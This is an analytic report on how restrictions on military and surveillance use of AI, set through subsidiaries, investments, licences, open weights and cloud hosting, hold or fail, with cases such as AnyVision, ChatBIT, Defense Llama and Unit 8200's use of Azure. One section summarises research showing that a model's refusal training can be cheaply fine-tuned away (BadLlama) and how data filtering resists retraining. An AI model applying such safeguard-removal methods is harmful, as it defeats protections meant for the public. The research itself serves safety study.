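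The July 2025 award to Google Public Sector doesn't meet the first condition for a workaround, because Google had dropped its weapons pledge five months earlier. If the award had come a year earlier, critics could have asked whether the "we" in the pledge included the subsidiary. Google was also open about the subsidiary's role. The subsidiary's vice president, Kelly (2025), advertised the award on Google's own website in *Google Public Sector awarded $200 million contract*. The arrangement does show that a laboratory's reluctance does little to restrict the rest of its corporate group. Even if DeepMind still refused every military customer, its refusal would not bind a sister company with the right to sell Gemini.

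There is little other public information about subsidiaries. Clarifai, an American image-recognition company, also had a government unit, but the company openly defended its work on Project Maven, so the unit didn't help it get around a rule of its own. None of these cases shows a developer creating a subsidiary to sell what its policy forbade. Developers may have little need to, since a host or contractor can make the same sale.

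### Microsoft's investment in AnyVision

The evidence on minority stakes is better, largely because of one investment. In June 2019 Microsoft's venture capital arm, M12, bought a stake in AnyVision, an Israeli company whose software picks out faces in live camera feeds and follows people from one camera to the next. M12 was one of several investors in a $74 million round, though Windows Central's *Microsoft pulls out of AnyVision investment following surveillance controversy* wrongly attributes the whole sum to Microsoft. According to Globes' *Rafael, AnyVision shareholders in talks on facial recognition JV*, AnyVision raised $31 million that June from M12 and two other funds, so Microsoft must have contributed less than that.

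Six months earlier, Microsoft had adopted six principles for facial recognition: fairness, transparency, accountability, non-discrimination, notice and consent, and lawful surveillance. Under the last, it promised not to deploy the technology where it believed this would endanger people's democratic freedoms. The fund M12 said in *Response from Microsoft* (2019) that AnyVision had agreed to comply with the principles as part of the investment. Microsoft also obtained the right to audit AnyVision. In effect, the investment included a flow-down clause that bound a company Microsoft didn't control to Microsoft's own principles.

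Within weeks, the Israeli press reported that AnyVision's software was being used to watch Palestinians inside the West Bank. In October, NBC News published a longer investigation, *Why did Microsoft fund an Israeli firm that surveils West Bank Palestinians?* (Solon, 2019). Five sources told Solon that the software powered a secret military project to track people throughout the territory. One said the project was nicknamed "Google Ayosh", after the search engine and a Hebrew term for the occupied territories, though Google had no part in it. The project had supposedly won AnyVision Israel's top defence prize in 2018. The award was classified, but Solon saw a photograph of the team accepting it.

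AnyVision's chief executive, Eylon Etshtein, first denied any knowledge of the secret project and threatened to sue NBC. The company later apologised for the outburst and denied having any West Bank project beyond the face scanners it supplied at 27 checkpoints where Palestinians cross into Israel. Solon also reported that Israeli police had used the software to track suspects in East Jerusalem. AnyVision replied that a video of this did not reflect an "ongoing customer relationship".

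Several former employees said that AnyVision didn't follow Microsoft's standards. They may have held a grudge, since they had left partly over broken promises about bonuses, but they had no obvious reason to invent a military project. If the prize was for what NBC's sources described, the project was at least a year old when M12 invested, and Microsoft could have asked about it then. Microsoft declined to explain how it had checked AnyVision's compliance before the investment.

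### What the audit did and did not show

Microsoft used its audit right. According to Biometric Update's *AnyVision facial biometrics not powering mass surveillance in West Bank*, it hired the law firm Covington & Burling, whose team, led by former US attorney general Eric Holder, interviewed AnyVision's employees and outsiders, watched demonstrations, and read company records and technical specifications. *Microsoft divests from Israeli facial-recognition startup* (O'Brien, 2020) reported that the auditors also reviewed AnyVision's accounts and visited its site in Holon.

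Microsoft and AnyVision announced the audit's result on 27 March 2020 in M12's *Joint statement by Microsoft & AnyVision* (2020). They said the evidence "demonstrated" that AnyVision's technology did not power the alleged mass surveillance programme in the West Bank and never had. Covington therefore "could not substantiate a breach" of the pledge that Microsoft asks of the facial recognition companies it invests in. But the auditors confirmed that Israel used the technology at the checkpoints.

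These two findings aren't equally strong. Auditors can fail to substantiate a breach because they didn't find enough evidence of one, but to show that a secret programme never existed, they need access to the places where it would have left traces. Covington acknowledged that "legal restrictions on the disclosure of sensitive information" had limited its review. If the Israeli army had been running such a programme, the details would almost certainly have been classified, so the restrictions could have hidden it from the auditors.

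The audit is still evidence in AnyVision's favour. A large military contract should appear in a company's accounts, and NBC's sources were anonymous. But the audit is stronger evidence that the auditors found no sign of the programme than that the programme didn't exist.

The audit of AnyVision's records also couldn't settle whether the checkpoint scanners were acceptable. Palestinians had to pass through them, while Israelis drove through separate checkpoints without such screening. Someone who thinks this endangers democratic freedoms disagrees with Microsoft about what its principle means, and Microsoft had refused to tell Solon exactly how it defined its principles.

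If NBC's sources were right, AnyVision broke a pledge that bound it, so the case was a breach rather than a workaround, although it is often described as Microsoft funding what it had promised not to do. There was neither a breach nor a workaround if the auditors were right. Microsoft's rule covered AnyVision, and Microsoft could threaten to pull out if the company broke it. But Microsoft had trouble seeing what AnyVision was doing, and a right to audit didn't solve that where secrecy law restricted access to information.

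### The sale of the stake, and SightX

Microsoft sold its shares in AnyVision anyway, and stopped making minority investments in companies that sell facial recognition. It explained that such investments "do not generally allow for the level of oversight or control" it has over its own technology. It said it would focus instead on commercial relationships, which gave it more of both. Globes' *Microsoft to sell AnyVision stake* (2020) reported that Microsoft kept its commercial cooperation with AnyVision. In September 2020 Microsoft was still selling AnyVision's civilian products, according to Hazani's *Rafael enters the computer vision market* (2020).

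AnyVision put dozens of employees on unpaid leave that March, amid the pandemic and Microsoft's exit, but most had returned by the autumn. Microsoft's departure didn't stop the company from raising $235 million from investors in 2021. It later changed its name to Oosto, and the American parking company Metropolis agreed to buy it for $125 million in shares, according to Globes' *Metropolis buys Israeli facial recognition co Oosto*.

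AnyVision also moved its military business into a new company, SightX. The state-owned arms maker Rafael took half the shares, and AnyVision's existing shareholders received the other half. AnyVision contributed know-how and patents. Globes cited industry sources who thought Microsoft's exit might have prompted the split, and Hazani considered the connection apparent.

SightX's first products were drones and a dog-like robot that could map a building and detect whether the people inside were armed. Rafael demonstrated them to military and security customers. It planned to add AnyVision's facial recognition to the drones later, according to Biometric Update's *Biometrics planned for AnyVision JV's first drones for military use*. In 2022 SightX began working with XTEND, which makes operating systems for military drones (Boguslavsky, 2022, *XTEND announces two new strategic collaborations*).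 The business database Startupim lists SightX as inactive since May 2025, though that is weak evidence by itself.

Microsoft announced its exit six months before the reports of the joint company, so it would be wrong to say that Microsoft owned part of SightX. M12's money may have helped to develop technology that ended up there, but nobody has shown this. SightX belonged to AnyVision's shareholders, not to AnyVision, so it wasn't AnyVision's subsidiary. Even if Microsoft had stayed, a pledge that covered only "AnyVision and its subsidiaries" would not have applied to the drones. AnyVision also kept its homeland security work, so the split would have done little for an investor worried about surveillance of civilians.

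### What a minority investor can do

An investor has the most power before it pays, when it can refuse the deal unless the company agrees to a covenant, a promise in the investment contract. Microsoft obtained one from AnyVision. A stronger covenant would state what happens after a breach, for example that the company must buy back the shares at the original price. To deal with a case like SightX, it would also have to cover affiliates and anyone who receives the company's patents.

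Information rights let an investor receive reports and sometimes inspect records. They can't override secrecy law, but the investor can ask the company to give notice before it accepts any classified work, without revealing what the work is. An investor that objects to military surveillance would then at least know when it could no longer check whether the company was involved in it, and could decide whether to keep its stake.

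An investor's nominee on the board hears about new business early and can argue against it. But one director among seven can't block a contract unless the investors have negotiated a veto. Directors also owe loyalty to the company, so the nominee can't simply enforce the investor's policies. The nominee may also lack the security clearance to hear about the contracts that matter most.

Selling the shares ends the investor's own involvement, but the buyer may have no objection to the work. The company loses nothing directly, because it received its money when it issued the shares. Threatening to sell can influence the company more than selling does, particularly if the company needs another round of funding and other investors would ask why a famous one had left.

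### The large stakes in AI developers

The biggest investments in AI are much larger than AnyVision's funding round, and in most of them the investor's influence doesn't come mainly from shareholder votes. Each percentage below is given with a date because it changes whenever the company issues new shares.

| Investor and company | Published size of the stake | Votes and board | Other sources of influence |
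|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft in OpenAI | About 27 percent (October 2025) | OpenAI's non-profit foundation appoints the board | A licence to OpenAI's models until 2032; cloud services |
| Google in Anthropic | 14 percent (early 2025) | No votes or board seat, according to court filings from that time | Computing power; sales through Vertex AI |
| Amazon in Anthropic | A minority stake, for which it had invested $8 billion by the end of 2024 | Anthropic's strategic partners mostly hold shares without votes | Computing power; sales through Bedrock |
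| Meta in Scale AI | 49 percent, for about $14.3 billion (June 2025) | Shares without votes; Scale's founder joined Meta but stayed on Scale's board | Meta's spending as a customer |

Microsoft's licence lets it sell GPT models to armed forces, and it would keep that right even if it sold all its OpenAI shares. As a shareholder, Microsoft also stands to gain from OpenAI's own military contracts, but its shares don't let it change OpenAI's usage policy.

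Google is an investor in Anthropic but doesn't follow Anthropic's use restrictions. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand to allow any lawful use in early 2026, and Google accepted similar terms in April. Google's deal was not a workaround of Anthropic's policy, because it concerned Gemini and relied on neither Claude nor an investment by Anthropic. Amazon and Google, whose shares in Anthropic carry no votes, could put far more pressure on it as suppliers and sales channels than as shareholders.

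Meta's position is the closest to control. Scale AI prepares training data for AI developers and works for the Pentagon, for which it had adapted Meta's Llama model before the investment. Meta's 49 percent stake is just below the usual threshold for an affiliate, and because the stake carries no votes, Meta is well short of voting control. But Meta paid $14.3 billion and hired Scale's founder, so it could surely get an answer if it asked for a covenant on military or surveillance work. Neither company has announced such a request. Because of the payment and the hire, Meta would also find it harder than M12 did to argue that a minority investor has too little oversight.

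### Anthropic's rule on who owns its customers

Anthropic also restricts customers based on who owns them. Its terms already barred use in some regions, including China, but companies from those regions could still get access through subsidiaries abroad until Anthropic closed this route in September 2025. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) bars any company whose ownership subjects it to control from an unsupported region, wherever the company operates. That includes any company more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such a region. According to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025), no American AI company had restricted sales in this way before.

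The rule deliberately disregards a subsidiary's status as a separate legal entity. A firm in Singapore could comply fully with the Usage Policy and still lose access because a Chinese company owns 51 percent of it. Anthropic argues that Chinese law can compel a parent company to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that the people at the subsidiary may be unable to resist. As an argument about control, this is sound, because a subsidiary's promise is less reliable if its owner can force the subsidiary to break it.

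A developer could apply an ownership test to business activities as well as locations, for example by refusing any customer whose majority owner sells mass surveillance tools. Ownership is often easier to check than use, since many countries keep public company registers. But an ownership test excludes harmless customers. Read literally, Anthropic's rule would shut out Volvo Cars, a Swedish company with a Chinese majority owner, even if its engineers only wanted help with brake software. An ownership test also doesn't stop an agency or contractor that has acceptable owners but a forbidden purpose.

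A joint company like SightX, whose two owners each hold exactly half, would not exceed the 50 percent threshold. Anthropic's broader wording about control could still cover such a company if the partner from the unsupported region had the deciding vote, much as British law eventually came to cover orphan subsidiaries. Because that wording is broad, a customer with a 40 percent Chinese shareholder can't be sure from the announcement alone whether it may use Claude.

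## Open-weight releases and licences that forbid military use

Anthropic can refuse a company over its ownership only because the company has to get access from Anthropic. Someone who downloads an open-weight model never has to contact the developer again. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* confirms that Meta can't see the inputs or outputs of downloaded Llama models unless users send them to Meta or publish them. Meta therefore has no logs in which to find a forbidden use and no account to suspend if it hears of one, though its licence can give it a legal claim.

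### What a licence can do once the weights are public

Meta's *LLAMA 4 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* requires users to follow an acceptable use policy. Anyone who passes on the files, or a product that contains them, must include a copy of the licence. But a customer who only sends questions to a model on a contractor's server receives no files and so no licence. The policy partly addresses this by forbidding licensees to let others use the model for banned purposes, which puts the contractor at fault if its customer does so.

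If someone breaks the policy, Meta can end their licence and sue for breach of contract, copyright infringement or both. The copyright claim is more useful because it applies even to people who never agreed to the licence, and courts can order infringers to stop. But it is uncertain whether copyright protects weights. American copyright law requires a human author, and a training program sets the billions of numbers in a model. If weights have no copyright, the licence is only a contract, and it doesn't bind a user who got the files through a file-sharing network without agreeing to it.

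Whether breaking a licence term infringes copyright also depends on the type of term. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), an American appeals court held that someone who ignores the conditions of a free software licence can infringe copyright, even though the author charges nothing. In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), another appeals court held that World of Warcraft players who used software robots broke their contract with the game's maker but did not infringe its copyright, because the ban on robots had nothing to do with copying.

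If a company retrains Llama for an army, it copies and alters the model, so Meta would have a reasonable argument for copyright infringement. That argument would be weaker against an officer who types questions into a copy that somebody else lawfully installed. Meta would then be left with a claim for breach of contract. Courts usually award the money the claimant lost through the breach, and Meta loses none when someone misuses a model it gives away.

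### ChatBIT

Meta's *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy* lists the military, warfare and espionage among activities that risk death or injury, but it bans any use "related to" them. Read literally, the ban would stop an air force mechanic from using Llama 2 to look up a spare part. The *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* repeats the ban and also forbids removing the model's safety measures.

*Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024), a Reuters report published on 1 November 2024, describes ChatBIT, a military chatbot that researchers linked to China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) built on Llama. Six researchers at three institutions, two of them under the PLA's Academy of Military Science, had presented it in a paper that June. They fine-tuned (further trained) a 13-billion-parameter Llama model on 100,000 records of military dialogue. ChatBIT was meant to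 process intelligence and answer questions for operational decisions, and the researchers hoped to extend it to strategic planning, simulation training and command.

Accounts differ on which Llama model the team used. Pomfret and Pang call it Llama 2 but date its release to February 2023, when Meta released the first Llama, and The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions* calls it Llama-13B. Meta had offered the first Llama only to researchers who applied for it, and the files leaked online within about a week. If the team used a leaked copy, they may never have accepted any terms, and their offence would be copying the model without permission rather than breaking an agreement. Meta didn't draw this distinction. Its director of public policy, Molly Montgomery, told Reuters that any PLA use of its models was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable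 use policy".

The paper is weak evidence that Llama helped the Chinese military. The researchers claimed that ChatBIT outperformed some models that were roughly 90 percent as capable as GPT-4, but they didn't explain how they defined performance or say whether anyone had put the tool into service. A good score on an undescribed test doesn't show that a chatbot would help a military commander. Reuters could not confirm ChatBIT's capabilities. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, called 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens, or pieces of text, that most language models learn from. Her comparison is a weaker reason for doubt than the undefined performance measure, because Llama had already learned from a vast amount of text and fine-tuning needs far less.

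The evidence that the PLA is interested in open models is stronger. Two researchers at the state-owned aircraft maker AVIC wrote that they had used Llama 2 to train strategies for airborne electronic jamming, and another June paper described using Llama for "intelligence policing". Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, told Reuters this was the first substantial evidence of PLA experts systematically trying to exploit open models. Outsiders know about these projects because the researchers published them, and Meta would have found nothing if the work had been kept secret.

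### Meta's exception and Defense Llama

Three days after the Reuters report, Meta opened Llama to American defence and national security agencies and their contractors. *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (Clegg, 2024) named 14 partners, including Lockheed Martin, Anduril and Palantir. Oracle was using Llama to combine aircraft maintenance documents so that technicians could diagnose faults faster. Scale AI was adapting it for tasks such as planning operations and identifying adversaries' weak points.

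Governments and contractors in Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand were getting similar access, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Engadget's *Meta opens its Llama AI models to government agencies for national security*. In September 2025 Meta extended access to France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea and the institutions of NATO and the European Union.

Meta probably planned the exception before the ChatBIT report, since it could hardly have recruited 14 companies over a weekend. The timing made the exception look like a response, and the report may have affected when and how Meta announced it. If Meta did plan it earlier, some contractors were building military versions of Llama while the only public rule forbade it. They presumably had private permission, so the exception would have existed before anyone outside could know about it.

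Gizmodo described the announcement as a shift away from Meta's own policy, but Clegg's post doesn't mention the ban. The ban was still in the Llama 3 version of the policy in August 2026, so someone who read only the policy would conclude that Lockheed Martin was in breach. Meta also invites government agencies and their partners to email requests for uses that the policy prohibits, and promises to consider them case by case.

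When Anthropic made its exceptions in June 2024, it listed the intelligence work they allowed and the uses that remained forbidden. Clegg listed neither, and wrote instead that countries are responsible for using AI ethically and in line with international law, so it is unclear whether Meta would object to an American agency using Llama to choose targets.

Scale AI, in which Meta bought a large stake the following year, called its model Defense Llama. According to *Big AI Pursues Military Contracts*, it is a fine-tuned version of Llama 3 that can help plan military operations and analyse an adversary's vulnerabilities. The public evidence of its abilities was also weak. That November, The Intercept reported on an advertisement in which Defense Llama recommended bombs for destroying a building, and weapons experts it consulted called the advice worthless. The licence allowed Scale's use but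 not the ChatBIT team's similar use of a similar model, because only Scale had Meta's permission.

### Licences with and without use limits

Clegg called Llama "open source" throughout his post, but Fortune (2024) pointed out that it doesn't meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI. The group's older definition for software rules out licences that forbid use in a particular field, so a licence that bans military use can't qualify. Meta describes its licence more carefully as a "bespoke commercial license".

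Responsible AI licences are meant to keep most of the freedom of open source while forbidding particular uses. BigScience, a research collaboration, wrote one for its language model BLOOM and then adapted it for other models as the Open RAIL-M licence. BigScience said the use restrictions let the licensor enforce the licence against misuse. A flow-down clause requires anyone who passes on the model, or an altered version of it, to impose the same restrictions. The standard restrictions cover such things as exploiting children, spreading disinformation to harm others and predicting who will commit a crime, but they don't mention military use. A developer that wants to forbid it has to add that restriction itself.

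A carelessly added ban on military use can be ineffective. ccBT, a small file-sharing project, prohibits military purposes through a responsible AI licence but also applies the GNU General Public License, which grants the freedom to "use the software for any purpose" and doesn't allow distributors to add restrictions. An army could easily argue that the GNU licence permits its use.

Permissive licences do not forbid military use. In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, two open-weight models with about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters, under the Apache 2.0 licence. The licence allows any use and mainly requires people who redistribute the files to keep its notices. OpenAI added a very short usage policy that requires users to obey the law. OpenAI warns users of its own services that they may "lose access to our systems" if they break its rules, but losing access would not stop someone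 from running gpt-oss on their own laptop.

CSET's *OpenAI's Open-Weight Models Are Coming to the US Military* (2025) summarises a Wired report that the models were attracting significant interest from the American military and its contractors, who wanted systems they could customise and run offline. At least one company, EdgeRunner AI, which makes offline assistants for soldiers, has fine-tuned the smaller gpt-oss model on 1.6 million records from military documents and websites. *EdgeRunner 20B* (2025) reports that the resulting model matched or beat OpenAI's GPT-5 on most of the company's tests, which covered combat, battlefield medicine and cyber operations. EdgeRunner wrote those tests, so its result needs some of the same caution as ChatBIT's, although it did at least describe them.

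OpenAI requires approval for national security work on its own services, and its 2026 contract with the Pentagon does not allow the models supplied under it to be installed directly on military hardware. But anyone may install OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models on that hardware without asking the company.

Meta has moved in the same direction. In August 2026 it released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model small enough to run on a laptop, under the Apache 2.0 licence (Meta, *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*). Fortune (2026) reported that Mark Zuckerberg published an essay the same day arguing for American open models as a challenge to Chinese ones. A contractor that Meta had refused permission to use Llama could have downloaded Muse Glimmer instead without asking for permission.

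Two months later Meta released a much larger model under a new licence. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) mentions "limited commercial terms" that let many developers use the model for free, but doesn't say whether the licence restricts military use. The model has 816 billion parameters and can run on two Apple desktop computers, so an army doesn't need a data centre, whose operator might ask what the model is being used for.

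| Release | Terms | Military use |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | Meta's own licence and use policy | Forbidden, with exceptions for the US, some allies and their contractors |
| Models under the standard Open RAIL-M licence | A list of forbidden uses that distributors must pass on | Not forbidden as such |
| gpt-oss | Apache 2.0, plus a duty to obey the law | Allowed if lawful |
| Muse Glimmer | Apache 2.0 | Allowed |
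| Muse Spark Open | Muse Model License | Not addressed in Meta's announcement |

### Enforcing a ban against a foreign army, a contractor and the US government

Suppose a developer releases a model under a licence like Llama's, with no exceptions, and three users break the ban on military use.

A ban on military use is hard to enforce against a foreign army. The licence covers the army on paper, and copyright treaties extend protection to most countries, assuming that model weights qualify for copyright. But the developer would have to sue either in the army's own country, where courts are unlikely to side with a foreign company against their armed forces, or in American courts, where foreign states have broad immunity and a judgment would be hard to collect. RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, wrote about ChatBIT that enforcement is difficult because people can modify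 a released model for purposes its developer never intended, including military ones. William Hannas, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Pomfret and Pang that he didn't see how anyone could keep China away from Western AI.

A licence is easier to enforce against a domestic contractor, which has assets, a reputation and lawyers who read licences, and can't ignore an American court. If the contractor sells military software built on the model to a private security firm, the developer can sue for damages and ask the court to stop the sales. Discovering the violation is harder. Llama's licence requires products to display "Built with Llama" prominently, but this helps only if the contractor follows that term while violating the ban on military use. More often, the developer would depend on a former employee, a competitor or a journalist to reveal the violation.

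Section 1498 of Title 28 of the US Code limits the developer's remedies if the contractor works for the US government. When the government infringes a copyright, or a contractor does so while acting for the government with its authorisation or consent, the owner's only copyright action is a suit against the government in the Court of Federal Claims for "reasonable and entire compensation". The court can award money, but it can't order an agency or its contractor to stop infringing.

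That compensation may be small. The US Navy installed 3D graphics software from the German company Bitmanagement on hundreds of thousands of computers without tracking users as the licence required. Bitmanagement sued, and an appeals court ruled in 2021 that the Navy had infringed its copyright. The Court of Federal Claims then awarded $154,400, far less than the company had wanted, because the court based the sum on how many people had probably used the software. A developer that gives its model away would find it even harder to show that a licence was worth much.

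Relying on contract law instead wouldn't help against the government, because contract claims go to the same court, which generally awards only money for those too. The developer might still have a contract claim against a contractor that accepted the licence, but persuading a judge to halt work the Pentagon has authorised would be difficult. A developer that bans military use can therefore get some money from the US government if it breaks the ban, but can't stop it from using the model.

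A licence that forbids military use still has some effect. Large contractors avoid software they have no right to use, because an unlicensed component can hold up a sale or an audit. Meta would have had little reason to announce an exception covering Lockheed Martin and Oracle if Llama's ban had meant nothing to them. But the ban deters only people who worry about lawsuits. A law-abiding Brazilian aerospace company would probably avoid Llama, but the researchers who built ChatBIT used it anyway.

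### Limits built into the weights

Developers can also try to make the model itself unsuitable for forbidden uses, so that they don't have to rely on courts. Many train their models to refuse requests that their policies prohibit. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), a survey of such policies, found that the risks Meta tried to reduce by training Llama 2 on human feedback correspond to that model's use policy. The examples it quotes are crime, hatred, self-harm and unqualified advice, so a model trained this way might still help a military officer with staff work even if it refused to help a terrorist.

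Refusals are also easy to remove. In *BadLlama*, Gade and colleagues (2023) spent less than $200 fine-tuning the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 until it answered harmful requests. The model kept its general abilities, because refusal training mostly suppresses answers and leaves the underlying knowledge in place. Meta's licence forbids removing safety measures, but that is unlikely to deter a user who is already breaking its ban on military use.

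Removing material from the training data is more thorough, since a model can't reveal what it never learned. The Chinese company Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it published in November 2026. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026), removing cyberattack material lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. The previous model had scored 33 percent. The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, but cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over the previous model. A likely reason is that attacking software requires much the same skill as finding and fixing bugs in it, and Moonshot wanted to keep that skill.

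How much a developer removed from a model determines whether retraining can restore it. In *Deep Ignorance*, Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text about dangerous biology out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. They then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of such text, and the filtered models resisted far better than models with safeguards added after training. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information included in the prompt, so an attacker with the right documents wouldn't need to retrain them.

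The result probably doesn't apply to Kimi's hacking skills. The biology models lacked a body of specialist facts, whereas Kimi can already do four-fifths of the tasks on the test. Someone who wants to recover the rest can build on that skill by training Kimi on the many public accounts of how attackers exploited real software.

Before release, a developer can measure how dangerous fine-tuning could make an open-weight model. OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and reported in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) that it still fell short of o3, one of OpenAI's closed models. That comparison was useful for deciding whether to publish gpt-oss in August 2025, but it can't account for better fine-tuning methods that appear after release, when OpenAI can no longer take the weights back.

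Most military uses of a model rely on ordinary office skills, such as translating messages, summarising reports and planning supplies, so developers have no separate military capability to remove. A model that can read an airline's maintenance manual can also read an air force's. Developers can weaken a model's knowledge of pathogens without ruining it for other users, but they can't do the same with its knowledge of logistics. A ban on military use restricts who uses a model and for what purpose, and the weights contain no information about either.

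### Whether an open release is a workaround

Whether an open-weight model lets a military get around a company's restrictions depends on the licence. Meta forbade the use of Llama for ChatBIT and made an exception for Defense Llama, so neither was a workaround. A permissive licence can allow one. If a foreign army used gpt-oss to sort intercepted phone calls, and its own law allowed this, the army would not breach the licence, although OpenAI would presumably have refused to sell it the same service.

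The rules on a developer's own service don't cover copies of an open model run elsewhere, so a reader who knows only those rules will overestimate how much the developer prevents. Calling this a workaround may seem harsh, since OpenAI published the licence for everyone to read. Open releases also have real benefits, including for hospitals that don't want to send patient records to another company and for researchers who study how models work. A developer can reasonably give up control over how its model is used because it thinks these benefits outweigh some military use it dislikes.

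Llama's ban on military use is more misleading than the Apache licence, which clearly allows such use. Readers of Llama's policy will think that armies may not use the model, although Meta has exempted the armies it approves of and can't stop the others. In practice, the ban mainly lets Meta choose among users who would have obeyed it anyway. That has some value, and Meta could keep it while stating next to the ban which governments are exempt and that it can't monitor anyone who downloads the files. Meta already admits that it can't monitor users, but in an answer about data privacy, where it presents this as a reason to choose Llama.

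## What a developer or host can see and stop after the sale

Meta can't see what people do with downloaded copies of Llama. A developer that keeps its weights private may know almost as little about how customers use its model, depending on which company runs it and what that company has promised its customers.

### Five places a model can run

A developer has the most control on its own service, because every request passes through its systems. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time and can sometimes intervene, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's ruling in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon. Anthropic says it gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue to cut off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party, and that it shut down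 attempts to abuse Claude in state-sponsored cyberattacks.

On a commercial cloud, the host can close an account and see how much storage and computing power the customer buys, but it has usually promised not to read the customer's data. The developer normally sees less than the host. A government cloud is a separate set of data centres that a host reserves for public agencies, often with stricter promises about who may see the data. Classified networks are cut off from the public internet, so a developer may hand over a model and have no further contact with it.

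| Setting | What the developer can see | What the developer can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Its own service | Requests and answers, in real time | Single requests or whole accounts |
| Commercial cloud | Usually no prompts, unless the customer has agreed to reviews | Accounts, normally with the host's help |
| Government cloud | Usually nothing that the agency types | Accounts, if the contracts allow it and the host cooperates |
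| Classified network | Nothing in Anthropic's case; OpenAI says it runs its own monitoring | In Anthropic's case, only the supply of newer models; OpenAI says it controls the safeguards |
| Downloaded weights | Nothing, unless users report or publish it | Nothing by technical means; it can sue |

### Unit 8200 and Microsoft's cloud

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, working with the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200 had used a "customised and segregated area" of Azure since 2022 to store intercepted Palestinian phone calls. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026) summarises the investigation. The unit reportedly stored millions of mobile calls a day from Gaza and the West Bank, which officers could replay and analyse. According to leaked Microsoft documents, 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data were held in the Netherlands and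 a smaller amount in Ireland, though it was unclear whether all of it belonged to Unit 8200. Intelligence sources said the military had used the calls to identify targets and prepare airstrikes in Gaza.

Microsoft's standard terms forbid customers to use its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. If Unit 8200 did so, as the Guardian reported, it broke a rule that applied to it rather than finding a way around one. Microsoft could cut the unit off, but it first had to find out what the unit was doing.

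Microsoft had already looked into the Israeli military's use of its technology. That May, Microsoft (2025) reported on an internal review and additional fact-finding by an outside firm, including interviews with dozens of employees. It had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, or that Israel's defence ministry had broken its terms. But Microsoft acknowledged that it couldn't see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on a government cloud that other companies supported. The finding therefore covered only part of the ministry's computing.

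After the Guardian's report, Microsoft hired Covington & Burling, the law firm that had audited AnyVision, to conduct a second review. On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith (2025), told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had "ceased and disabled" some services to a unit of Israel's Ministry of Defense, including cloud storage and AI.

### Why the evidence came from journalists

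Smith told employees that Microsoft had not opened any of the ministry's files. The reviewers examined Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. These records supported parts of the Guardian's report, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Such records can show what a customer bought and what Microsoft's staff wrote about it, but not what is on a recording.

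Smith thanked the Guardian because some of its sources outside Microsoft had information that the company "could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments". He was describing a promise to customers, not a technical barrier.

That promise doesn't fully explain why journalists found the problem first. The Guardian had relied partly on leaked Microsoft documents, and Covington found its evidence in Microsoft's own records, so the first review could presumably have found some of the same material. The reviewers may have missed it because they didn't know what to look for. Microsoft said the Guardian's report had added "precise allegations".

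Another possible reason is that headquarters didn't know what its Israeli subsidiary knew. According to The Decoder, the Israeli newspaper Globes reported that Microsoft had investigated whether the subsidiary was open enough with headquarters about the ministry's use of its systems. *Microsoft Israel chief to step down over spy probe* (Arab News, May 2026) reported that the subsidiary's general manager, Alon Haimovich, was leaving after the inquiry. Several managers responsible for governance reportedly left too.

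Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, its final report on the matter, doesn't mention these departures, but it promises a closer look at how Microsoft manages employees' security clearances in certain countries. Employees who hold a government clearance may be legally unable to tell their own managers what a customer is doing, so a company can be unaware of it even when some of its staff know.

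Microsoft still acted without reading the files. It discussed the suspension with the ministry and gave officials a chance to show that their use had complied with its terms. Other hosts could also stop serving a customer whose purchases fit a forbidden use and who won't explain them, while leaving the customer's data private. They may sometimes cut off an innocent customer whose work is too secret to explain.

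### What continued after the withdrawal

Microsoft still supplies the ministry with software, professional services, Azure storage and computing, and AI services, including translation. It also continues its cybersecurity work for Israel. In Access Now's *Joint letter to Microsoft regarding Israeli military use of Azure*, several rights groups complained that Microsoft had not disclosed which services it had suspended and which remained active. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the ministry could still translate intercepted calls through a subscription Microsoft left active.

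The suspension probably came too late to affect the stored calls, and Microsoft couldn't end the surveillance by ending its own part in it. Unit 8200 appears to have moved the calls out of the Netherlands within days of the Guardian's report, about seven weeks before Microsoft's announcement, according to extracts in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Israel/OPT*. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud. Neither the Israeli military nor Amazon responded to the Guardian.

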